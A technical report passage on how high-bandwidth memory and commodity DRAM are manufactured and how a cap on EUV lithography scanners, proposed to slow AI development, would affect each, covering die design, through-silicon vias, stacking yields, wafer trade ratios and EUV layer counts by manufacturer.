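# Separating High-Bandwidth Memory from Commodity DRAM under a Cap on EUV Lithography

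## What are HBM and commodity DRAM, and what would an EUV cap restrict?

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers and phones. It holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a type of DRAM made by stacking several memory chips, usually 8, 12 or 16, on a base chip. The stack sits beside a processor so that data can move between them very fast. Most leading AI chips rely on HBM. Nearly everyone else buys commodity DRAM, standard parts that several makers sell to many customers.

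High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and commodity DRAM start on the same production lines. The newest of those lines print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Some people who want to slow AI development therefore see ASML as the place to intervene. An EUV cap, which would limit the number, delivery or use of these machines, would slow the supply of AI chips but also affect the memory in phones and laptops. The alternative is an HBM cap, which would limit only HBM, at some later step in its manufacture.

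### Cells, dies, wafers and nodes

A DRAM chip is a grid of cells that store one bit each. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes the cell as one transistor and one capacitor. The capacitor holds a small electric charge or none, and the transistor lets charge in or out. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and switches on its transistors, while a bitline runs along each column and carries the charge. A full capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons, which spread over a bitline with roughly five times the cell's capacitance, so the signal is very weak. A circuit at the end of the bitline, the sense amplifier, compares the signal with an idle neighbouring line and boosts the difference, which also refills the cell. Because capacitors leak, the chip has to repeat this refresh as often as about every 32 milliseconds, even when the data isn't being read, which is why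 the memory is called "dynamic".

Manufacturers build these cells on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and then cut the wafer into hundreds of rectangular chips called dies. A common DRAM die holds 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory contains eight of them. A node is a generation of the manufacturing recipe. Each new one packs the cells more tightly and gets more bits out of a wafer. The current family goes by the name "10 nm-class", and its generations carry letters: 1x, 1y, 1z, then 1a, 1b and 1c. (Micron writes the last three as 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma.)

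Every type of DRAM on the market uses the same kind of cell. According to Patel and colleagues, the types differ almost entirely in the circuits around the cell array, which move data on and off the chip.

| Type | Where it goes | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | PCs and servers | Largest capacity, on plug-in modules |
| LPDDR5X | Phones, laptops, some AI server processors | Low power over short wires |
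| GDDR6X | Gaming graphics cards | High bandwidth at low cost, but more delay and more power |
| HBM3E, HBM4 | AI accelerators | Highest bandwidth, at a high price |

An HBM die has 256 data connections, while an LPDDR chip has 16. Each HBM die also needs copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, to carry signals and power up through the stack. These holes take up room and need extra processing, and a finished DDR5 wafer cannot be turned into HBM. But up to that point, Patel and colleagues call the fabrication methods broadly similar for all types. The same wafer line can supply either product, depending on which die design the manufacturer runs.

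Three companies make that choice for most of the world: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They held more than 95% of the DRAM market in 2024, according to *The Memory Wall*. In the mid-1990s the industry had more than twenty manufacturers. The same three are the only companies making HBM at a globally competitive scale, according to *High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the research organisation RAND. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, prints its memory with older equipment because export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so an EUV cap would not affect its production lines.

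### Why AI chips need bandwidth

An AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs AI models, mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Only a small fraction of those numbers fit on the chip. The rest are stored in memory, and the arithmetic units are idle until the next batch arrives. To generate each new token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read the language model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the text so far.

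The bottleneck is the edge of the chip. In the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that all of a chip's data connections leave through its edges, usually with HBM on two sides and links to other chips on the other two. He compares what HBM4 and DDR5 can deliver through the same length of edge.

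One HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres. In that width it has 2,048 data lines, each making about 10 billion transfers a second:

2,048 bits × 10 billion per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second.

DDR5 fits 64 or perhaps 128 data lines into the same width, at up to about 8 billion transfers a second:

64 bits × 8 billion per second ÷ 8 = 64 gigabytes per second, or 128 gigabytes per second with 128 lines.

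HBM4 therefore moves 20 to 40 times as much data through each millimetre of die edge. The largest die that a standard scanner can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres, so its two long sides have room for four to six HBM stacks. Those two sides can carry 10 to 15 terabytes a second with HBM4, but less than 0.8 with DDR5.

Suppose a stack holds 36 gigabytes of weights and the model must read all of them once per token. HBM4 can deliver them about 70 times a second, which limits each user to roughly 70 tokens a second. DDR5 through the same length of chip edge can deliver them two to four times a second. Operators can serve many users from one read of the weights, but each extra user adds another KV cache to read, and Patel thinks much of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused with DDR. A wafer of DDR5 yields three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, but accelerator buyers give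 that up for speed.

### What EUV lithography does

Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, chemicals wash away part of the coating, and etching or deposition then transfers the pattern into the chip. Chipmakers repeat this process dozens of times to build up a chip in layers. A pass is one exposure of one wafer for one layer.

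The wavelength of the light sets how fine the pattern can be. The usual rule of thumb is

half-pitch ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k is a process factor, about 0.3 in good practice. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43 nm. Standard EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. A manufacturer without EUV can still reach finer patterns by repeating exposure or etching steps, a technique called DUV multi-patterning. It takes more steps and more time, and CXMT has no other choice.

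EUV light is hard to produce and direct. The scanner makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Matthew Yglesias, citing the journalist Clive Thompson, says EUV took $9 billion and 17 years to develop. Works in Progress' *The world’s most complex machine* (2026) traces ASML's monopoly to its bet on EUV long before the technology worked.

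Governments already restrict these machines by destination, but nobody limits how many scanners Samsung or Micron may buy. ASML needs a Dutch permit to export them, and none may go to China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch government called the reach of a US bill, the MATCH Act, over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners.

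### Three forms of EUV cap

A limit on quantity could take at least three forms: a stop to new deliveries, a ceiling on installed scanners, or a ceiling on exposures. Each would restrict production quite differently. As an example with invented figures, a memory maker with ten scanners, each capable of a million passes a year, can print two million wafers a year if its DRAM needs five EUV passes per wafer.

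If ASML stops all new deliveries, those ten scanners keep running. Output can still grow, because engineers can speed up installed machines. A 20% gain would lift the line to 2.4 million wafers. A ban on new deliveries is the easiest cap to enforce, because it binds one company in one country, and it most hurts firms that have yet to build their lines. It doesn't settle whether ASML may keep supplying parts and service. Without them, the installed machines would gradually fail and the line would shut down.

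A ceiling on installed scanners would fix the number at ten but let the owner replace old machines with new ones. If the new machines were 50% faster, the same ten slots would print three million wafers. Someone would also have to know where every scanner is, which is harder than it sounds, even for a machine that can cost $200 million. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*). ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

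A ceiling on exposures would allow ten million passes a year on any machines the owner likes, so a manufacturer would gain nothing from faster scanners. It could still stretch its allowance by moving one of the five layers back to DUV multi-patterning, so that ten million passes cover 2.5 million wafers instead of 2 million. This form of cap comes closest to limiting what EUV produces, but it is also the most intrusive, because inspectors would need the scanners' logs, which would give them a fair picture of each company's output. A tool for enforcement may already exist. *Building the Pause Button*, a web page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

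None of these forms of the cap depends on what the chip is for. The maker could turn the two million wafers into DDR5 or HBM, and would choose by price. Patel already sees DRAM moving from phones to AI, because buyers of AI chips sign longer contracts and accept higher margins. An EUV cap alone could therefore reduce the DRAM supply for phones before the supply for accelerators. A regulator could try to prevent this by allotting passes to particular products, but an inspector at the scanner would then have to tell a wafer bound for HBM from one bound for DDR5.

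### Who argues for a limit at this point

*You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (Paul van Gerven, 2026), dated 9 July in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, is a reply to an opinion piece by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten in the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. According to Van Gerven, Maheshwari and Barten want ASML to sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. He thinks their concerns are justified but their remedy is wrong, because he believes only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI.

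The two sides may be closer than that suggests. Barten, who works at the Existential Risk Observatory, also co-wrote a study of such agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. The two sides seem to differ on whether a Dutch sales rule is worth having before an agreement exists. The rule would be a test of the buyer with no numerical limit, so it fits none of the three forms of cap. It is hard to say whether SK hynix would pass, because it makes memory and its customers develop the AI.

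At a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent verification and require the same of their own business customers. If this demand is taken literally, a memory maker would have to get the same commitments from Nvidia and from every phone company it supplies.

Other writers have treated lithography as one control among many. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and only two of them include export controls on chipmaking equipment and caps on chip production. One, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes an international register of critical equipment, with EUV scanners in its top tier and machines for producing HBM in its third. The other, *An International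 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under its draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs, tracks new AI chips and controls exports of the inputs for making them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds the option of inspecting factories to check that they don't exceed a cap on the number of chips they make. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes control of chipmaking equipment as the most upstream point of enforcement, and says governments could use it now. Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, has a different aim and would withhold ASML's machines from the United States until Europe gets access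 to advanced American AI models.

Nobody appears to have published a rule for how an EUV limit would treat ordinary DRAM. PauseAI observes that SK hynix, Samsung and Micron use EUV to make HBM, but does not discuss ordinary DRAM. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and technical feasibility, and exclude commercial costs. They find that the draft by Scher and colleagues includes export controls on non-AI chips, but that category does not mention memory. Without an exemption, an EUV cap would cover DRAM by default, because the EUV scanners on a DRAM line are like any others.

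## At which steps does making HBM differ from making commodity DRAM?

An exemption for ordinary memory would need a point in the factory where a wafer bound for HBM differs from one bound for DDR5. Most of the process is the same for both. In its article *HBM*, the equipment maker Applied Materials says that HBM adds about 19 materials steps, such as etching and plating, to the roughly 700 process steps of ordinary DRAM. Ten are done on the front of the wafer and nine on the back. The article dates from around 2024, when stacks held up to eight dies, and its count doesn't include the stacking.

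The table lists the steps in order, from design to finished accelerator. The order from via etching to moulding comes from *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025), slides from the market research firm TrendForce. All three manufacturers etch their vias at the same stage.

| Step | What happens | Compared with commodity DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Die design | Engineers lay out the chip | Changed |
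| Transistors and cells | Hundreds of steps build the memory array | Shared |
| Via etching and filling | Machines cut deep holes and fill them with copper | Added |
| Upper metal layers | Wiring connects the circuits and the vias | Shared process, different pattern |
| Front bumps | Plating tools grow tiny solder-capped pillars | Changed |
| Temporary carrier | A second wafer supports the first | Added |
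| Grinding | Grinders thin the wafer until the copper shows | Changed |
| Back bumps | Plating tools grow pillars on the other side | Added |
| Dicing | A saw or laser cuts out the dies | Shared |
| Stacking | Bonders join the dies on top of a base die | Added |
| Moulding | Resin encloses the dies | Changed |
| Testing | Testers check the dies and then the stack | Changed |
| Interposer | A packaging company mounts the stack beside the processor | Added |

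The finest patterns, which need EUV, are in the cell array, so most of the EUV work on an HBM wafer is finished before the steps specific to HBM begin.

### A different die before any stacking

HBM and DDR5 dies use the same kind of memory cell but arrange the cells differently. A DRAM die divides its cells into banks, blocks that can each open a row independently of the others. Micron told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that an HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has 128, according to ServeTheHome's coverage of the same talk. HBM gets its speed by running many banks at once. An HBM3E die can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 die, and the wiring that carries this data takes up area that could hold cells.

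Power delivery takes up more die area. The dies in a stack draw their current from below, through the vias, and refreshing the cells uses a lot of it. In HBM3E, SK hynix spread the power vias all around the die instead of placing them in two groups, which raised the number of vias almost sixfold and cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75% (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall*).

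By HBM4 the count had passed 20,000 vias per die, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The copper itself covers very little. At 5 µm across, 20,000 vias have a total cross-section of about 0.4 mm². But each via needs space around it. If each takes a square 30 µm wide, which is the spacing of SK hynix's current bumps, the vias occupy

20,000 × 0.03 mm × 0.03 mm = 18 mm²,

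or about an eighth of a die measuring roughly 12.8 by 11 mm. This is a rough estimate, since designers can place some vias closer together than others.

The manufacturer therefore chooses the product before the first exposure. The scanner projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer from a template called a mask, and switching a line from DDR5 to HBM means loading a different set of masks. An inspector with a list of which masks belonged to which product could tell the wafers apart at the scanner, but would depend on the manufacturer for that list because the scanner does the same job with either set.

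HBM and commodity DRAM also share process nodes. Hsu lists SK hynix's HBM3E and HBM4 dies on its 1b node, Micron's on 1-beta and Samsung's HBM4 on 1c, all of which are also used for commodity DRAM.

### Copper through the silicon

Manufacturers cut the vias after building the transistors and cells but before adding the upper layers of metal wiring, so the industry calls the process "via-middle". They do it at this stage because copper put in earlier would not survive the heat needed to make transistors, and holes cut later would have to go through finished wiring.

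Silicon Almanac's illustrated explainer *Chips on chips* describes the steps. An etching machine cuts a hole, typically 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep. The wafer is 775 µm thick at this stage, so the hole ends well inside the silicon. Deposition tools then line the walls with an insulator, a barrier that keeps copper atoms from drifting into the silicon, and a thin seed layer of copper. Plating fills the rest, and polishing removes the excess from the surface. Because the hole is ten times as deep as it is wide, it is difficult to line evenly, and Applied Materials warns that gaps in the seed layer leave voids in the copper. Its engineers also have to keep the temperature low to protect the circuits already on the wafer.

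The wafer then returns to the ordinary route for its upper wiring. According to Patel, Xie and Bennett, converting a DDR line to HBM mostly requires adding via tools and more bump capacity. They call the via tools the main bottleneck in conversion and say this is why the industry now quotes HBM capacity as via capacity.

That measure misses some HBM wafers. The top die in a stack has nothing above it, so it needs no vias and has bumps on only one side. In a 12-high stack, one DRAM die in twelve therefore skips via formation, the most distinctive part of the process. The measure also includes a small amount of commodity DRAM, because some high-capacity server modules contain DDR5 dies stacked with the same kind of vias.

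### Bumps, grinding and dicing

Next, plating tools form micro-bumps on the front of the wafer so that the dies can be connected. Each bump is a copper pillar capped with tin-silver solder. The wafer then goes face down onto a temporary carrier, because it will soon be too thin to support itself.

Grinders remove silicon from the back until the wafer is about as thin as the vias are deep, and etching then exposes the vias' copper ends. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) gives a typical thickness of 30 to 50 µm, so more than nine tenths of the original wafer is gone. Manufacturers also thin commodity wafers before packaging, but they don't have to stop at the depth where thousands of copper vias appear. Plating tools then add bumps to the back of the HBM wafer, the carrier comes off, and a saw or laser cuts the wafer into dies. Thin dies tend to bow, so Applied Materials sells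 a process that deposits a film on the back of the wafer to counteract this.

### The base die

The stack also needs a base die, a bottom chip made on a separate wafer. It passes data, commands and power between the processor and the DRAM above. Through HBM3E, it was a simple chip that memory makers built with their own DRAM technology. TrendForce's analysts describe it as little more than a pass-through for signals in I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*.

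HBM4 has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, and two of the three makers have moved the base die to a logic process, the kind used to make processors. Logic transistors are smaller and faster than those made on a DRAM line. Samsung's move to its own 4 nm process helped cut the operating voltage of the data connections from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, according to SemiAnalysis. SK hynix has no such process and buys its base dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce says this is because a memory maker would have to spend billions on equipment it needed only for this part.

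In Hsu's August 2025 forecast, the sourcing changes with HBM4E, the next version. The forecast distinguishes standard stacks from custom ones, where the buyer adds its own circuits to the base die.

| Memory maker | HBM4 | Standard HBM4E | Custom HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, logic process | TSMC or Samsung, logic process |
| SK hynix | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, 3 nm |
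| Micron | Own process, in Hiroshima | TSMC, 4 nm | TSMC, logic process |

Micron's own statements fit the Micron row. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) say it designs and makes both the base and the DRAM dies of its HBM4 in-house. For HBM4E, it has announced a partnership with TSMC on standard and custom base dies, according to Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry's Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules*. Samsung's plans may have changed since Hsu's forecast. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) mentions reports that Samsung will use its 2 nm process for custom base dies, with samples in 2027.

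A custom base die makes a stack more useful to its buyer. In the standard design, a large interface takes up area on both the base die and the processor. Hsu expects custom designs to need fewer than 1,000 data lines between the two chips, which would save power and free space on the processor for arithmetic.

The shift also means that an EUV cap would affect newer HBM stacks at the foundry as well as on the DRAM line. TSMC's 12 nm process doesn't use EUV, but its 4 nm and 3 nm processes do. The foundry's share of the effect is small, since a 12-high stack has twelve DRAM dies and only one base die of about the same size.

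### Four ways to join the dies

Bonding requires lining up thousands of bumps, filling the gaps between the dies and keeping very thin silicon flat. Manufacturers have tried different methods.

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), in which each die carries a layer of film. A thermocompression (TC) bonder places the die on the stack and presses down at more than 300°C, which melts the solder and makes the film flow around the bumps. The pressure helps to flatten a warped die but also puts stress on the bumps, and repeating the full heating cycle for every die is slow.

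SK hynix developed mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). A machine stacks all the dies, and one pass through an oven at below 300°C melts all the solder joints at once. A liquid moulding compound then fills the gaps and encloses the stack in a single step. The process handles many stacks at a time. According to TrendForce, the compound conducts heat about twice as well as the film, which matters because heat from the lower dies has to travel up through the stack.

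Without pressure, though, thin dies can bend before the solder melts. For 12-high stacks, SK hynix therefore turned to what it calls Advanced MR-MUF. A TC bonder first fixes each die in place with low heat and little force, and the whole stack then goes through the oven as before. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett write that SK hynix has avoided thermocompression, but they also describe its reliance on TC bonders from the Korean company Hanmi. Both are true because SK hynix has avoided the slow version of thermocompression but still needs the bonders for its 12-high stacks.

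Hybrid bonding would remove the bumps. Manufacturers polish two faces until they vary by no more than about 0.2 nm, leaving the copper pads a few nanometres below the surrounding insulator. The insulating surfaces stick together on contact at room temperature. Heating to 200–300°C then expands the copper until the pads meet and join. The resulting stack is thinner and conducts heat better, but a single speck of dust smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart across many pads.

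No manufacturer uses hybrid bonding for HBM in volume. Samsung committed to it for HBM4 in May 2025, but SK hynix said in August 2026 that it doesn't expect to use it before HBM5 (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*, 2026). In *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, Chiang (2026) doubts even that timing because of cost and problems with process control. Hybrid bonding will need different machines from today's TC bonders, so a cap that named only TC bonders would not cover it.

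### The height limit

The delay comes from the limit on stack height set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, which was 720 µm through HBM3E and is 775 µm for HBM4. The HBM4 limit matches the thickness of the wafers that processors are made from. Packaging companies grind the processor and the memory stacks level so that one cooling plate can touch all of them, and a taller stack would stick up above the processor. Makers could in theory start with thicker logic wafers, but Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that existing equipment can't take them.

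Within this height, every extra layer has to come from thinner dies or narrower gaps. Hsu estimates that a 16-high HBM4 stack needs dies of 20 to 25 µm with gaps of about 5 µm. At the upper end, that gives

16 × (25 + 5) = 480 µm,

which leaves just under 300 µm for the base die, the moulding and the extra thickness of the top die, which has to be sturdier than the others. Tom's Hardware gives about 50 µm per die for SK hynix's 16-high stack, but sixteen of those would come to 800 µm before any gaps.

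Hybrid bonding would eliminate the gaps between dies, but the extra 55 µm of stack height let manufacturers reach 16 layers with bumps. The industry is now discussing heights of 825 to 900 µm for 20-high stacks, which would postpone the switch to hybrid bonding again.

### How losses build up in a stack

Suppose each bond succeeds 99% of the time, and one bad bond ruins the whole stack. The share of good stacks is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every bond. A stack of 8 DRAM dies has 8 bonds, because the lowest die also has to join the base die. The results are:

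- 8-high: 0.99^8 ≈ 92%
- 12-high: 0.99^12 ≈ 89%
- 16-high: 0.99^16 ≈ 85%

Patel, Xie and Bennett work through the same example and get yields of 92% for 8 layers and 87% for 12. They say the exponent is the number of layers minus one. That would give seven bonds and a 93% yield for eight chips, so their 92% must assume eight bonds above a base die. Their 87% is slightly too low however the bonds are counted, since even thirteen would give 88%.

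To get the same 92% from a 16-high stack, a manufacturer would have to raise the success rate of each bond from 99% to 99.5%, halving the failure rate. Stacking is harder than the formula implies because small faults add up, so a slight tilt that does no harm in one layer can become too large over several layers. The formula also fits TC-NCF better than MR-MUF, where all the joints form in the same oven and may fail together.

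A failed 12-high stack wastes twelve DRAM dies and a base die, so manufacturers test the dies before stacking them. If 95% of the dies on a wafer worked and nobody tested them, only 0.95^12, or 54%, of 12-high stacks would contain no bad die. In commodity DRAM, a bad die in an ordinary single-die package wastes no other dies.

### Testing and the interposer

SK hynix tests the finished stacks again at wafer level before system-level packaging, ServeTheHome reports. The test is meant to keep bad stacks off the interposer, the slab of finely wired silicon under the processor and its memory. An HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor, packed more closely than an ordinary circuit board allows. The interposer can hold them at that spacing and also keeps them short. TSMC sells the best-known version of this packaging under the name CoWoS.

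Mounting usually takes place at a packaging company, after the stack has left the memory maker. Although this is an obvious step at which to recognise HBM, a rule that defined it by its silicon interposer would soon miss some of it. In July 2026 JEDEC released SPHBM4, a standard for stacks with 512 data lines, a quarter of HBM4's number, according to Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*. With fewer lines, the stack can sit on a cheaper organic substrate without an interposer. The standard aims at HBM4-class bandwidth, so each line must run about four times as fast as HBM4's.

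### Why a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area

The trade ratio measures how much wafer area a gigabyte of HBM takes compared with a gigabyte of DDR5. It depends on how densely each die stores bits and on how many of those bits end up in a working product:

trade ratio = (commodity density ÷ HBM density) × (commodity yield ÷ HBM yield).

Patel, Xie and Bennett give densities for two SK hynix products, DDR4 at 0.296 gigabits per mm² and HBM3 at 0.16. Both use the 1z node, so the gap comes from the design of the die and not from the age of the process. It gives

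0.296 ÷ 0.16 = 1.85.

HBM would therefore take 85% more wafer area than commodity DRAM even if every stack worked. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of 12-high stacks work, which raises the ratio of wafer areas to 1.85 ÷ 0.89, or about 2.1. If the memory maker also builds the base die on its own line, as all three did for HBM3E, a 12-high stack uses thirteen dies to provide the capacity of twelve, and the ratio rises to about 2.3.

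Micron's figure of three is still higher than 2.3. Lower yields on the HBM wafers themselves could explain the difference. The share of printed dies that work would have to be about three quarters as high on HBM wafers as on commodity wafers, for example 68% against 90%. These percentages are hypothetical because manufacturers keep their yields secret, but Patel, Xie and Bennett think wafer processing causes more of HBM's yield losses than stacking does. Part of the gap could also arise because Micron compares HBM3E with DDR5, while the densities above are for older products.

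Market data offer a separate check. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of each year, and its share of total DRAM bits. For 2026 the shares are 22% of wafers and 9% of bits. Commodity DRAM then gets 91% of the bits from 78% of the wafers, so the ratio of bits per wafer is

(91 ÷ 78) ÷ (9 ÷ 22) ≈ 2.9.

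| Year | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The match with Micron's figure is good but a little lucky. HBM's share of wafers grows during the year, so the year-end share is higher than the average share that produced the year's bits. Using the midpoint of 18% and 22% for 2026 lowers the ratio to about 2.5. Comparing HBM with the newest DDR5 alone would raise the ratio, because the commodity figure includes older products that store fewer bits per wafer. Rounding also adds uncertainty, since a bit share of "9%" could be anywhere from 8.5% to 9.5%, which puts the 2026 ratio between 2.7 and 3.0 when calculated from the year-end wafer share.

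Higher estimates fit these numbers less well. TrendForce (2025) reported that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times the production capacity of standard DRAM, and that GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, takes 1.7 times. At a ratio of four, 22% of the wafers would yield less than 7% of the bits. But TrendForce forecasts 9%, and the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya expects HBM to reach nearly 10% of bit demand in 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). A ratio of two and a half to three better describes the HBM shipping in 2026 as a whole.

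The ratio is likely to rise as HBM4 replaces HBM3E. Micron told investors in December 2025 that its "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" only increases with later generations. By June 2026 it was citing more than three times the wafer capacity per bit, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron benefits from saying this because it helps justify high prices, but the changes in the die also suggest a higher ratio. HBM4 has twice as many banks and data lines as HBM3E, and SK hynix and Micron build both on the same nodes, so smaller cells don't offset the added area. Hsu estimates that the die grows by around 15%. If capacity per die and yields stay the same, that alone would raise a ratio of 3 to about 3.5.

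Micron is moving DDR5 to 1-gamma, which it expected to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026, while its HBM4 stays on 1-beta. Each wafer it gives to HBM4 therefore displaces more DDR5 bits than before. Samsung may give up fewer bits for now, because it builds its HBM4 on 1c and has denser cells to offset the extra circuits. Micron plans to move HBM4E to 1-gamma in 2027, which would close the part of the gap that comes from using an older process, but the additional data paths, power lines and vias would still take space from the cells.

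## How much EUV does each kind of memory need?

The amount of EUV a DRAM wafer needs depends on the manufacturer and the node, and hardly on whether the wafer becomes HBM or DDR5, because both use the same kind of cell array. On the newest nodes, the number of EUV layers ranges from none on Micron's 1-beta to six or seven on Samsung's 1c, compared with 20 or more on a 3 nm processor wafer.

### Layer counts by manufacturer and node

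Memory makers seldom publish these counts. Most of the figures below come from Korean newspapers citing unnamed industry sources. The most reliable come from company announcements and from TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart to see how manufacturers built them.

| Maker | Node | EUV layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1a | One or two | Press reports one, teardowns show two |
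| SK hynix | 1b | Four | Press |
| SK hynix | 1c | Five or six | Press |
| Samsung | 1a | Five | Company announcement |
| Samsung | 1b | Probably five to seven | Inferred from 1a and 1c |
| Samsung | 1c | Six or seven | Press |
| Micron | 1-beta | None | Teardown |
| Micron | 1-gamma | One | Press |
| CXMT | G4 | None | Export controls |

Sources disagree on how many EUV layers SK hynix's 1a node uses. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, relaying a ZDNet Korea report, gives one layer for the company's fourth-generation node, though it misprints the name as 1c. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identifies EUV at two levels, metal 1 (the lowest level of wiring) and the storage node landing pad (a tiny conducting pad that connects a cell's transistor to the capacitor above it). TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5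 DRAM Transistor Characteristics*, a teardown of a smaller 1a die, found EUV at the same two levels. Both counts could be right if a single exposure prints the pads inside the cell array and the first wires outside it.

The reported number of EUV layers in SK hynix's 1c DRAM has grown over time. In July 2024, TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* put it at five. Later, DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix expands EUV in 1c DRAM* put it at more than five, and Zuhair's *SK Hynix Reportedly Ramps 1c DRAM to Six EUV Layers* put it at six.

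Samsung was the first to ship DRAM made with EUV, in March 2020. In October 2021 it announced five EUV layers on its 14 nm (1a) node. TrendForce puts the number for 1c at up to seven. *The number of EUV layers will be reduced by 30%* (Lee, 2025) quotes an industry insider who says that Samsung had planned eight or nine and cut the number to six or seven to improve yields. Finer patterns are harder to etch cleanly, so each additional EUV layer makes the steps after it more difficult.

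Micron was the last to adopt EUV. It had planned to do so in 2024 but delayed by a year because of a slump in PC sales, according to Shilov (2023), in *Micron to Bring EUV to Japan*. TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* confirms that 1-gamma is the company's first production DRAM made with EUV. TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025) cites a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that 1-gamma uses one EUV layer.

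The number of EUV layers in DRAM can still grow, but there is a limit. In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) estimates that about ten DRAM layers are too fine for a single DUV exposure. Samsung already prints most of those with EUV.

### How Micron got by with DUV

Micron's 1-beta is the best evidence of what a memory maker can do without EUV. TechInsights' *Micron LPDDR5 16 Gb Non-EUVL Chip Found in Apple iPhone 15 Pro* calls it the first fifth-generation DRAM on the market, and Micron made it entirely with DUV scanners.

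ASML gives 38 nm as the finest half-pitch its DUV scanners can print, which means lines about 76 nm apart. The lines in 1-beta DRAM are much closer together. Choe (2025) measured wordlines every 34 nm, bitlines every 39 nm, and strips of active silicon, where the transistors sit, every 24 nm (*Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, TechInsights slides).

Spacer patterning closes the gap. To make lines 39 nm apart, a manufacturer first prints temporary lines 78 nm apart and coats them with a thin film. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line. After another etch removes the temporary lines, two thin ridges remain where each of them stood, now 39 nm apart. The ridges then act as the stencil for etching the layer below. Repeating the trick halves the spacing again:

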